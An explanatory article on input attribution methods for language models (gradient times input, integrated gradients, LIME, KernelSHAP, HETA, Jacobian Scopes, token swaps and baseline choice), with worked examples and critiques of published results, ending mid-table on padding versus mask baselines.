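# Why input attribution is hard to apply to large language models: discrete text, baseline choice and the cost of perturbation

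## What do input attribution methods compute?

Input attribution methods explain individual outputs of machine-learning models by giving each part of the input a number, called an attribution score, for that part's influence on the output. In an image classifier the parts are usually pixels or patches of pixels, and in a language model they are words or pieces of words.

Developers use the scores to check whether a model reaches its answers for sensible reasons. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of unseen posts right. Unlike the accuracy figure, the scores for one post showed that the prediction relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged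 to the atheism class.

The best-known methods date from 2016 and 2017 and were first tested mostly on image classifiers and on text models far smaller than today's. Anyone who applies them to a current chat model has to choose which number the scores should explain, whereas for a classifier that number is largely fixed.

### The number that a score explains

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or part of a word from a fixed vocabulary, and the model represents each token at its input by an embedding, a vector with hundreds or thousands of coordinates. Current chat models are decoder-only models: they read from left to right and predict the next token. At each step the model computes one number for every entry in the vocabulary, the entry's logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

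$$P(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\exp(\ell_t[y_t])}{\sum_{v} \exp(\ell_t[v])}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens already produced, and $\ell_t[v]$ is the logit of vocabulary entry $v$ at step $t$. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on everything before it.

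*Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (Madsen, Reddy and Chandar, 2021) notes that explanations by input features "can only explain one scalar", which in practice means one class or one token at one step. The analyst therefore chooses which number to explain before computing anything. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) explains the probability of each output token of an English-to-German translation system in turn, and finds that "und" depended mostly on "and". The method in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) explains the logit of the next token. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025) explains the sum of the log-probabilities of all the tokens in an answer.

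These choices are not interchangeable. A prompt word that raised every logit by the same amount would raise the chosen token's logit but leave its probability unchanged. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) lists five things an analyst has to state before attribution scores have a fixed meaning: the number being explained, what the analyst holds fixed, which output is at issue, how the model generates that output, and which features can receive a score.

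An analyst reporting attribution scores also has to state which tokens were eligible to receive them. When a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir", the words "Le chien est" are already part of its input by the time it predicts "noir". If these words are eligible, they receive much of the total attribution because they help predict the next word. If the analyst holds them fixed and scores only the prompt, "black" scores highest. Nguyen treats both results as correct, for different purposes. On 120 factual questions put to OLMoE-1B-7B, a decoder-only model, the tokens the model had generated received 29% of the total attribution when they were eligible, and the question received 25%.

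From here on, $f(x)$ denotes whichever number the analyst has chosen, as a function of the input $x$.

### Scores from gradients

The gradient of $f$ consists of its partial derivatives $\partial f/\partial x_i$, one for each input feature. Each derivative gives the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone changes by a tiny amount. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the limits of this with a model that predicts an investor's capital in ten years from two investments, $C = 1.05\,x_1 + 10\,x_2$. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so an extra unit of money does far more in the second investment. But suppose the investor put 1,000 into the first and 20 into the second. The first then yields 1,050 of the final capital and the second only 200. To get those contributions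 one multiplies each derivative by the feature's value, and that product is the method known as gradient times input:

$$\text{score}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a language model the $x_i$ are coordinates of embeddings, but analysts usually want a score for each token. Summing the products over all coordinates of a token's embedding gives one signed score per token. Some analysts instead take a norm of the gradient (a measure of its length), but, as Madsen and colleagues note, a norm cannot distinguish tokens that raise the output from tokens that lower it.

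*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) also interprets the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the feature were zero. The estimate assumes that the slope at the actual input stays the same all the way to zero, so it goes wrong when the function bends in between. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU, a standard component of neural networks, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and is flat afterwards. At $x=2$ its gradient is zero, so gradient times input gives $x$ a score of zero, even though moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1.

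Integrated gradients (IG), the method they propose, repairs this by collecting gradients along the way. It starts from a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for absent information, and moves in a straight line to the actual input:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The integral is the average gradient of feature $i$ along the path. In the ReLU case with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the average is one half, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives the right answer, 1. Computers replace the integral by a sum over $m$ evenly spaced points:

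$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i) \cdot \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

With one step and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients reduces to gradient times input. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the approximating sum within 5% of the integral, though their translation system needed up to 1,000. For text, they used an all-zero embedding as the baseline.

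IG can rank the tokens of a prompt differently for an output token's probability and for its log-probability, because it samples gradients from the whole path. At any single input, the gradients of the two rank the prompt tokens identically, since log-probability rises and falls with probability. But the probability changes along the path, so the two gradients weight the intermediate points differently.

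### Completeness and sensitivity

The ReLU case violates an axiom that Sundararajan and colleagues call sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in exactly one feature and their outputs differ, that feature must receive a nonzero score. A companion axiom requires a score of zero for any feature the function does not depend on.

IG satisfies both, and it has a stronger property, completeness. The scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline:

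$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = f(x) - f(x')$$

To prove completeness, let $g(\alpha)$ be the output at the point a fraction $\alpha$ of the way along the path. By the chain rule, the derivative of $g$ is the sum over features of $(x_i - x'_i)$ times the partial derivative at that point. Integrating from 0 to 1 shows that $g(1) - g(0)$ equals the sum of the IG scores. Completeness implies sensitivity, because when only one feature differs from the baseline, every other feature scores zero and that feature's score must equal the whole difference in output. Completeness can also be used to check the arithmetic, since the approximation needs more steps if the scores don't add up to $g(1) - g(0)$. Ancona and colleagues note that other papers call this property "summation to delta" or "efficiency".

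Completeness does not determine how the total is divided among the features. Any smooth path from the baseline to the input produces scores with the same sum, but different paths divide that sum differently. Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight line by symmetry, proving that it is the only path that always gives equal scores to two features with equal values and interchangeable roles in the function. This is a reason to prefer the straight line as a convention, but it does not show that the resulting division matches anything inside the model.

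### Scores from removing words

Perturbation methods remove part of the input, run the model again and compare the outputs, without using gradients. For example, suppose a toy sentiment classifier scores "good" as +1, "not" as 0, "not good" as −1 and an empty text as 0. How much did each word contribute to the −1 for "not good"?

Leave-one-out removes one word at a time from the full text:

$$\text{score}_i = f(x) - f(x \text{ without } i)$$

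Removing "not" leaves "good", so "not" receives −1 − (+1) = −2. Removing "good" leaves "not", so "good" receives −1 − 0 = −1. The scores sum to −3, three times the quantity they are supposed to explain, because leave-one-out counts the joint effect of the two words twice. Separately, the words would add up to 0 + 1 = +1, but together they give −1, so their joint effect is −2, and each word's score includes all of it.

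The method has a long record in text analysis all the same. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, erased words from film reviews and recorded the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct sentiment label. Their models were recurrent networks, which predate the transformer design of current language models. Some words received negative scores, meaning that the model did better without them. "Bonehead" was one, in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", a sentence whose correct label is strongly positive. For prompts and generated responses, *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) defines a close relative, the logarithm of a ratio:

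$$A_\mu = \log \frac{\Pr(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt})}{\Pr(\text{response} \mid \text{prompt without token } \mu)}$$

A large positive value means that the token made the response much more probable. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so this is leave-one-out applied to the response's log-probability.

LIME, the method that Ribeiro and colleagues introduced with their newsgroup example, removes several words at a time. It draws many random subsets of the words, runs the model on each, and fits a simple linear formula to the results. A subset of parts left in place is a coalition, and a vector $z$ records it with a 1 for each part present and a 0 for each part absent. The formula is the surrogate model:

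$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_i \phi_i z_i$$

LIME chooses the coefficients to minimise the weighted squared error $\sum_z \pi(z)\,(f(z) - g(z))^2$. The weight $\pi(z) = \exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$ shrinks as the distance $D$ between the altered text $z$ and the original grows, at a rate set by $\sigma$. Ribeiro and colleagues also cap the number of words with nonzero coefficients so that a person can understand the result. These nonzero coefficients are the attribution scores.

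For "not good", with weights of 1 for the full phrase, 1/2 for each single word and 1/4 for the empty text, and no cap on the number of words, the best fit has coefficients of −4/3 for "not" and −1/3 for "good". A different $\sigma$ would change the weights and therefore the coefficients. The fitted formula also gives −7/9 for the full phrase, while the classifier output it is meant to explain is −1.

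### The Shapley value and KernelSHAP

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed what is now a standard way in game theory to divide a joint result among its contributors. The method adds contributors one at a time, credits each with the change it causes when added, and averages that credit over all possible orders. This requires a value function $v$, which assigns a number to every coalition (subset of contributors). The four sentiment scores define such a function for the two words, which can be added in two orders.

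| Order of arrival | Change due to "not" | Change due to "good" |
|---|---|---|
| "not", then "good" | 0 | −1 |
| "good", then "not" | −2 | +1 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −1 | 0 |

The scores of −1 for "not" and 0 for "good" sum to −1, the difference between the outputs for the full phrase and the empty text, so completeness holds. Each word gets its separate effect plus half of the joint effect: 0 − 1 for "not" and 1 − 1 for "good". "Good" changes the output by +1 when it is added first and by −1 when it is added after "not". These changes average to zero, even though the classifier does use the word.

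For $M$ parts, the general formula groups the orders by the coalition $S$ already present when part $i$ arrives:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

$N$ is the set of all parts, and $|S|$ is the number of parts in $S$. The fraction is the probability that, in a random order, exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

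Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, connected this formula to LIME. They observed that LIME and several other methods produce a surrogate of the same linear form, and they proved that the Shapley values are the only coefficients that meet three conditions. The surrogate must match the model on the full input, a part missing from the input must receive zero, and if a model changes so that a part contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, that part's score must not fall. LIME's weights are chosen heuristically and do not in general produce the Shapley values.

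Other weights do. KernelSHAP, the method that Lundberg and Lee derived from this result, fits the same linear formula by least squares with

$$\pi(z) = \frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{|z|}\,|z|\,(M - |z|)}$$

where $|z|$ is the number of parts present. The weight is infinite for the empty coalition and for the full one. In practice this means that the fit must be exact at those two points, so $\phi_0 = v(\varnothing)$ and the scores must sum to $v(N) - v(\varnothing)$. For "not good" that leaves one condition, that the two scores sum to −1, and two coalitions to fit, each with weight 1/2. KernelSHAP minimises

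$$\tfrac12 (0 - \phi_{\text{not}})^2 + \tfrac12 (1 - \phi_{\text{good}})^2$$

subject to that condition, and the minimum lies at −1 and 0, the Shapley values again. The surrogate is wrong by a full point on each single word. No linear formula can reproduce a negation, and the weights only determine where the error goes.

Shapley values and IG satisfy overlapping lists of axioms but can still disagree. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$, with a baseline of zero for both. IG attributes the whole output of 1 to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller variable all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley value gives each variable one half, because raising either one alone from zero leaves the output at zero. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

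### What the definitions take for granted

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace such disagreements to choices made before a method is applied to any data. They classify methods whose scores are meant to add up to an output by five choices: the value function, the baseline, the path from baseline to input, the distribution from which altered inputs come, and, for methods that pass a score backwards through the network layer by layer, the rule for dividing the score at each layer. In one of their examples, changing only the baseline changes the scores. For $f = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), IG gives one half to each variable from the baseline (0, 0), but gives everything to $x_2$ and nothing to $x_1$ from the baseline (1, 0). They conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions.

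Three assumptions matter most for text. The first, made by gradient times input and IG, is that inputs can vary gradually. In the "not good" example, let $a$ and $b$ measure how far "not" and "good" are present, from 0 to 1. The formula $b - 2ab$ reproduces all four sentiment scores, and IG from the empty text then gives −1 for "not" and 0 for "good", as the Shapley value does. The formula $b - 2a^2b$ reproduces the same four scores, but IG gives −4/3 and +1/3. The two formulas differ only where a word is partly present, which never happens in actual text.

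All the methods described here, except the bare gradient, also assume that removing words from the input is well defined. The toy classifier came with a score for the empty text and for each word alone. A real model has to receive some input in place of the missing words, and Madsen and colleagues consider the need to keep these altered inputs valid for the model a major disadvantage of KernelSHAP.

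LIME, KernelSHAP and the Shapley value also assume that the input has few enough parts to remove in many combinations. Two tokens can be kept or removed in four combinations, and each additional token doubles that number. Prompts to current models often contain thousands of tokens.

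## What does a gradient tell us about a word that cannot be changed gradually?

If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and embeds each one as a vector of 2,000 numbers, the possible inputs at one position of a prompt are 100,000 isolated points in a 2,000-dimensional space. Gradients exist because the model's formulas also give an output everywhere between those points, even though no text produces the inputs in between.

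Let $e$ be the embedding of one token, with the rest of the prompt fixed. For a step of small length $\varepsilon$ in a direction $u$,

$$f(e + \varepsilon u) \approx f(e) + \varepsilon\, u \cdot \nabla f(e)$$

If a token's embedding moves by less than the distance to the nearest other token's embedding, the new point does not correspond to any token, so the gradient describes edits that nobody can make to a text.

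A model's outputs on real texts do not determine its gradient. The formulas $b - 2ab$ and $b - 2a^2b$ agree on every text in the "not good" example, but at the full phrase their derivatives with respect to $a$, the presence of "not", are −2 and −4. Removing "not" raises the score by 2 under both formulas, so the first derivative matches the size of the effect and the second is twice as large.

### Estimating a swap

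An analyst can use the gradient to estimate what would happen if another token, with embedding $e'$, took the place of the current one. On the straight line from $e$ to $e'$, the output starts to change at the rate $(e' - e) \cdot \nabla f(e)$. If that rate held all the way, the total change would be

$$f(e') - f(e) \approx (e' - e) \cdot \nabla f(e)$$

For example, suppose a token has the embedding (1, 2), the gradient is (0.5, −1) and a candidate has the embedding (3, 1). The difference between the embeddings is (2, −1), so the estimated change is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−1) = 2.

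The estimate takes very little compute. One backward pass, the computation that produces gradients, covers every position in the prompt, and multiplying the gradients by the table of embeddings covers every candidate replacement. A 500-token prompt with a vocabulary of 100,000 has 50 million possible swaps, and testing them directly would take a separate run of the model for each one.

The slope rarely stays the same over such distances, so the estimate can be far off. One example is the function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. Suppose that three tokens have the one-coordinate embeddings 0, 0.5 and 2.

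| Swap | Gradient at the start | Estimated change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 to 2 | 1 | +2 | +1 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |

This flattening is called saturation. A gradient taken on the flat part gives an estimate of zero for every move, and a gradient taken on the steep part gives too large an estimate for a long move. Only the last swap stays within a region where the slope is constant.

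Softmax also saturates. With the other logits fixed, the derivative of a token's probability $P$ with respect to its own logit is $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 at $P = 0.5$ but about 0.001 at $P = 0.999$. When a model is nearly certain of its next token, the gradient of that probability is close to zero for every prompt token, even one whose removal would change the answer. The factor $P(1-P)$ is the same for every prompt token, so it doesn't change their ranking, but gradient estimates of the effect of swapping a token can be far too small. Taking the gradient of the logit instead avoids this problem.

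For a smooth function, Taylor's theorem gives the size of the error. With $\Delta = e' - e$, it is

$$\tfrac12 \left| \Delta^\top H(\xi)\, \Delta \right|$$

where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, at some point $\xi$ on the line between the two embeddings. For the same curvature, a swap over twice the distance has four times the error.

### Adding second derivatives

In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) conclude from this formula that attribution needs second derivatives. They argue that gradients and IG can both fail in flat regions, using $\text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$ as an example. At (0, 0) the output and the gradient are both zero, yet moving $x_1$ to 2.1 raises the output to 0.1. IG from the baseline (−1, −1) also assigns zero to both variables, because the function is flat along the whole path.

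The example is weaker than it looks because the output is 0 at both the baseline and the input, so there is no difference for IG to divide up and its zeros are correct. The Hessian is zero there too. Pramanik and colleagues extend the argument to smooth functions such as softplus, $\log(1 + e^z)$, which is almost flat when $z$ is very negative. But at $z = -10$ its first and second derivatives are both about 0.000045. Second derivatives help where the slope is zero only at a single point, as at the bottom of $x^2$, but not on a long flat stretch.

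HETA does not rely on them alone. Its score for token $i$ is

$$\text{score}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i)$$

$M_i$ is the token's share of the information that flows to the predicting position. HETA estimates it from the model's attention weights, which set how much each position takes from earlier ones, and from the size of the vectors passed along. $S_i$ measures the second derivatives for the token's own embedding. For $I_i$, HETA masks the token, runs the model again and uses KL divergence to measure how much the predicted probabilities for the next token change. Both weights are 0.5 by default.

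$I_i$ is thus a perturbation score and can detect the drop in the saturation example that both derivatives miss. $S_i$ is harder to defend. Pramanik and colleagues present it as capturing interactions between tokens, but their formula for estimating it omits every second derivative that involves two different tokens. In $b - 2ab$, the interaction between "not" and "good" appears only in that mixed derivative, and the words' own second derivatives are zero. The sum also mixes units. Rescaling all embeddings and adjusting the first layer to compensate would change $S_i$ but not $I_i$.

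HETA's reported advantage over other methods is large on some metrics and very small on others. Pramanik and colleagues tested four decoder-only models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. One of their faithfulness metrics, Soft-NC, measures how far the output distribution shifts when they perturb the input according to the attribution scores. On GPT-J 6B, in a test of associations between distant words, HETA scored 10.3 and the next-best method 2.05. When they deleted tokens in order of attribution score on the same model and test, HETA scored 0.60, the runner-up 0.59 and IG 0.52.

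They also built 2,000 paragraphs that each join part of a story to a science passage containing the answer to a question. They measure the share of attribution on the relevant words of the science passage minus the share on the story. All shares sum to one, so this difference cannot exceed 1. The paper reports values from 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA, which therefore cannot be the quantity it defines.

The Hessian term also contributes least. In one test, Pramanik and colleagues transplanted evidence into a distracting context and checked whether any of the five top-scoring tokens came from the evidence. At least one did in 86% of cases with the full method, 77% without the Hessian term, 73% without the masking term, and 70% without $M_i$.

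The HETA paper reports a running time about 1.4 times that of gradient or perturbation methods. That ratio seems too low for a comparison with a plain gradient, which takes one backward pass per prompt, because HETA needs a masked run and several second-derivative computations for every token. Oddly, HETA on GPT-J took 455 seconds per 1,000 examples at both 512 and 1,024 tokens. At 2,048 tokens it took 1,230 seconds, but a simplified Hessian and overlapping windows of text reduced this to 580 with a small loss of faithfulness.

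### Jacobian Scopes

Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, keep to first derivatives of the network but vary what they differentiate. Just before it computes the logits, a decoder-only model has a single vector $y$, the final hidden state. The logits are $Wy$, where the matrix $W$ has one row per vocabulary entry. The Jacobian $J_t$ contains the derivatives of all coordinates of $y$ with respect to all coordinates of token $t$'s embedding. Given a direction $v$ in the space of $y$, the score is

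$$\text{Influence}_t = \lVert v^\top J_t \rVert_2$$

A tiny nudge $\delta$ to the embedding moves $y$ by about $J_t\delta$, which is a move of $v^\top J_t \delta$ along $v$. Among nudges of length $\varepsilon$, the one in the direction of $v^\top J_t$ has the largest effect, $\varepsilon \lVert v^\top J_t \rVert_2$. The score is therefore the greatest effect per unit of length of any tiny nudge, but there may be no word in that direction. One backward pass gives the scores for all tokens. In a timed example, it took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward run.

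The three variants differ in $v$. Semantic Scope uses the row of $W$ for a chosen output token, so the score is the norm of the gradient of that token's logit. In LLaMA-3.2 1B, it linked the prediction "liberal" to the word "Columbia" in the prompt, and "conservative" to "the South".

Fisher Scope covers the whole next-token distribution. The obvious approach, taking the gradient of the KL divergence between the predictions before and after a nudge, fails because the divergence has its minimum at no nudge, where its slope is zero. For small nudges it is instead about

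$$\tfrac12\, \delta^\top J_t^\top F J_t\, \delta, \qquad F = W^\top\big(\text{diag}(p) - pp^\top\big)W$$

where $p$ lists the next-token probabilities. $F$, the Fisher information matrix, depends only on $W$ and $p$, so the method needs no second derivatives of the network. Fisher Scope takes $v$ to be the leading eigenvector of $F$, the direction in which a small move of $y$ changes the predictions most. With only two tokens in the vocabulary, this is the difference between their rows of $W$. A nudge that raises both logits equally then counts for nothing, whereas Semantic Scope would count it.

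Temperature Scope sets $v$ to the direction of $y$. Lengthening $y$ multiplies all the logits by the same factor and makes the distribution more peaked, so this score shows which tokens can change the model's confidence. Liu and colleagues recommend it for forecasting series of numbers, where many neighbouring values are plausible.

To test the scores, they replaced the embeddings of the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and recorded the fall in the log-probability of the correct next token. They used six models from the LLaMA-3.2, Qwen2.5 and Gemma-3 families, with 1 to 4 billion parameters. They took 1,000 passages each from LAMBADA, where the model predicts the last word of a story passage, and IWSLT2017, where it predicts the last word of a German-to-English translation. They compared their method with gradient times input and IG, taking a norm to convert the scores from both to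 unsigned values.

In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the best Scope significantly outperformed the best comparison method. One comparison was inconclusive, and IG outperformed the best Scope on Gemma-3 4B for translation. Picking the best of three Scopes gives them some advantage, but Fisher Scope alone had a better average than both comparison methods in 11 of the 12 settings. Semantic Scope did in only six. Fisher and Temperature Scope did well even though neither uses the correct answer, on which the test depends.

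But the margins are small. On LAMBADA with LLaMA-3.2 1B, the combined score was 0.26 for randomly chosen tokens, 1.28 for gradient times input and 1.32 for Fisher Scope, so gradient times input already achieves nearly all of the improvement over chance. The results also depend on the choice of replacement. When Liu and colleagues used the embedding of a padding token instead of zeros, a Scope came first or tied for first in all 12 settings, but its lead on the Gemma-3 models was never more than 0.05.

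These results are evidence that, as a group, the tokens to which the output is locally sensitive tend to be ones the model relies on. They do not show that an individual token's score predicts the effect of removing it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the method describes only the linear neighbourhood of the input, so its scores would also be zero at a saturated point.

### Replacing a token with its neighbours

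Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, also start with an infinitesimal change. They define a token's sensitivity as the change in the distribution of the model's responses per unit of perturbation, as the perturbation shrinks to zero. But they point out that tokens allow no such limit, because the smallest possible edit is to swap a token for the nearest other one. Their method makes that swap and runs the model. It needs a separate embedding function and the ability to sample responses, but no access to the model's internals.

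For each token, the method finds several nearest neighbours and swaps them in one at a time. It samples several responses to the original prompt and to each altered one, because responses can vary even when the prompt stays the same. It converts the responses to embeddings, so that two wordings of the same medical advice count as similar. If a swap has no effect, responses to the altered prompt should resemble the original responses about as closely as the original responses resemble one another. The method computes an effect size and a p-value for any departure from this, and averages both over the neighbours.

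The p-value is an advantage over a heat map of scores. In a clinical example, Rauba and colleagues highlight the five words with the largest effects, but none of the effects is statistically significant. A reader who saw only the highlighting could easily have mistaken noise for a finding.

The evidence for the method is otherwise limited. Rauba and colleagues don't benchmark it against other methods, on the grounds that the task is new. Across seven models, the rank correlations between different models' word scores ranged from −0.07 to 0.44, with a correlation of 0.14 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They take this as a sign that the models differ in what they are sensitive to. Noisy scores would also produce low correlations, although the correlation between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 stabilized as the number of samples grew.

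Replacing tokens with their neighbours also makes effects hard to compare across tokens. Some tokens have a close synonym nearby, while the nearest neighbour of others may be a word with the opposite meaning that occurs in similar sentences. Rauba and colleagues list the varying distances between tokens and their neighbours as one of the method's limitations. The method also needs many responses. Testing 100 tokens with five neighbours each and 20 samples per neighbour requires 10,000.

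### Nudge, swap or removal

Three ways of measuring a token's effect can give different results, all of them correct. In the earlier example of the saturating function at $x = 2$, suppose the nearest other token is at 1.5. Changing $x$ slightly or replacing the token with this neighbour leaves the output unchanged, but setting $x$ to zero lowers it by 1.

| Method | Change to the token | Computation for a prompt of $T$ tokens |
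|---|---|---|
| Jacobian Scopes | Nudge | One forward and one backward pass |
| First-order swap estimate | Swap, extrapolated from a nudge | One forward and one backward pass |
| Nearest-neighbour method | Actual swap | Many sampled responses per token |
| Leave-one-out | Removal | $T + 1$ runs |
| HETA | Nudge (second derivatives) and masking | $T + 1$ runs plus second derivatives |

Whether to swap a word or delete it depends on what the analyst wants to know. Rauba and colleagues give the example of a request for legal advice in which the answer should not depend on the person's name. Swapping the name for another tests this directly, whereas deleting it would leave a different and possibly ungrammatical request. To find out whether the model needed a particular clause of a contract, the analyst has to delete the clause. Computing a gradient takes little compute, so the analyst can use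 it to choose which tokens to test first, but a score near zero is not a reason to skip a token.

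## What should stand for a missing word in integrated gradients?

Integrated gradients (IG) gets around saturation by collecting gradients along a path that starts at a baseline $x'$. To build this baseline, the analyst has to choose an embedding for every token in the prompt that stands for the token's absence. A black picture is a fairly natural baseline for images, but a vocabulary has no word that means a word is missing.

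### Three baselines with the same output

Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the output at the baseline is close to zero. The scores then add up to roughly $f(x)$, by completeness, so a reader can ignore the baseline when interpreting them.

But several baselines can have an output of zero and still give different scores. Take $F = x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. Sarpong and Commey compared the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) for this function. A third baseline, (−1, 0), reverses the result of the second. On the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1), $x_1 = -1 + 2\alpha$ and $x_2 = \alpha$, so

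$$\text{IG}_1 = 2\int_0^1 \alpha\, d\alpha = 1, \qquad \text{IG}_2 = \int_0^1 (-1 + 2\alpha)\, d\alpha = 0$$

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The scores sum to 1 in every row, as completeness requires. For any baseline $(b, 0)$, the output is zero and the scores are $(1-b)/2$ for $x_1$ and $(1+b)/2$ for $x_2$. Changing $b$ can therefore produce any division of the total while the baseline output stays at zero. With $b = -3$, for example, $x_1$ gets 2 and $x_2$ gets −1.

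The scores differ because each baseline sets up a different comparison. At the baseline (1, 0), $x_1$ already has its final value, so IG measures only the effect of raising $x_2$. With the baseline (−1, 0), $x_1$ is negative for the first half of the path and positive for the second. Raising $x_2$ therefore lowers the output in the first half and raises it by the same amount in the second, so $x_2$ gets a score of zero.

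The same thing happens with words. The toy sentiment classifier scores "not good" as −1, and both the empty text and "not" alone as 0. If the classifier follows the formula $b - 2ab$, IG gives −1 to "not" and 0 to "good" when the baseline is the empty text, but 0 to "not" and −1 to "good" when the baseline is "not". Both baselines are real texts with an output of zero, yet IG attributes the whole result to a different word in each case. The first set of scores explains why "not good" scores lower than an empty text, and the second explains why it scores lower than "not". An analyst who wants to compare a text with a specific alternative can use that alternative as the baseline.

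An analyst who averages over several baselines still has to choose them and justify their weights. In the example of $x_1 x_2$, averaging the scores from (1, 0) and (−1, 0) equally gives ½ to each variable, but weighting the first baseline three times as heavily gives ¼ to $x_1$ and ¾ to $x_2$.

Sundararajan and colleagues ask that a baseline "convey a complete absence of signal" as well as produce a low output. A low output alone is not enough, because a tiny, carefully designed change to a photograph of a microscope can bring a classifier's score for "elephant" down to zero. If that photograph were the baseline for explaining a picture of an elephant, the attribution scores would partly reflect the microscope. The added requirement rules out the altered photograph but doesn't single out one baseline, since, as they note, an image of pure noise shows no objects either.

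### Candidates for a missing token

Sundararajan and colleagues use the all-zero embedding vector as their baseline for text. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words embeddings with small norms, so in the limit a word of no importance would have the zero vector. They concede that, unlike a black image given to an image model, the zero vector is not a valid input to a text model.

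The argument from small norms is weaker for current models. LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma models rescale each token's vector to a standard length before each layer processes it. The unscaled vector is also carried forward, but halving an embedding leaves the first layer's rescaled input essentially unchanged, so a short embedding can still have a large effect.

The padding token is a common alternative because most software already includes one in the vocabulary, and it fills positions that hold no text. But models normally ignore padding, so training probably teaches them little about how to interpret it. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that an untrained padding embedding could happen to lie close to some words and far from others. Words close to it would tend to receive small scores, because IG multiplies each gradient by the distance from the baseline.

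*Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (Sinha Roy and Kundu, 2024) also argues against padding, but for the opposite reason. It suggests that pre-training or fine-tuning may have changed the padding embedding, so that it is no longer neutral. The model's training determines which objection applies.

Some vocabularies include an unknown token, which stands for words outside the vocabulary. If the token appeared often in training, the model has learned to treat it as a rare word rather than as the absence of a word. Many current vocabularies can represent any text using smaller pieces, so they have little or no use for an unknown token.

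Using the mean of all the embeddings in the vocabulary as the baseline favours no particular word. But the mean isn't a token either, and nothing in training teaches a model to treat it as a missing word.

In models such as BERT, the mask token has the strongest case for having a learned meaning, because BERT is trained to predict words hidden by mask tokens. Enguehard argues that the mask embedding should ideally be equally close to every word's embedding, since the token has stood in for words of every kind. This is plausible, but Enguehard does not measure the distances. IG's usual baseline also replaces every token, and a text made up entirely of mask tokens is unlike BERT's training passages, in which only a minority of tokens are hidden.

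### Padding against the mask token

Enguehard tested both tokens as baselines on BERT and two related models, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. All three are much smaller than current chat models and process text in both directions. Each had been fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews from three datasets: SST2, IMDB and Rotten Tomatoes.

Two of the tests were comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness measures how much the prediction falls when the test hides the highest-scoring 20% of words, so a larger fall is better. Sufficiency measures how much it falls when the test hides low-scoring words, so a smaller fall is better.

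| Dataset | Model | Comprehensiveness: padding | Comprehensiveness: mask | Sufficiency: padding | Sufficiency: mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | DistilBERT | 0.251 | 0.445 | 0.273 | 0.151 |
| SST2 | RoBERTa | 0.227 | 0.405 | 0.315 | 0.226 |
| SST2 | BERT | 0.235 | 0.345 | 0.398 | 0.352 |
| IMDB | DistilBERT | 0.186 | 0.534 | 0.201 | 0.043 |
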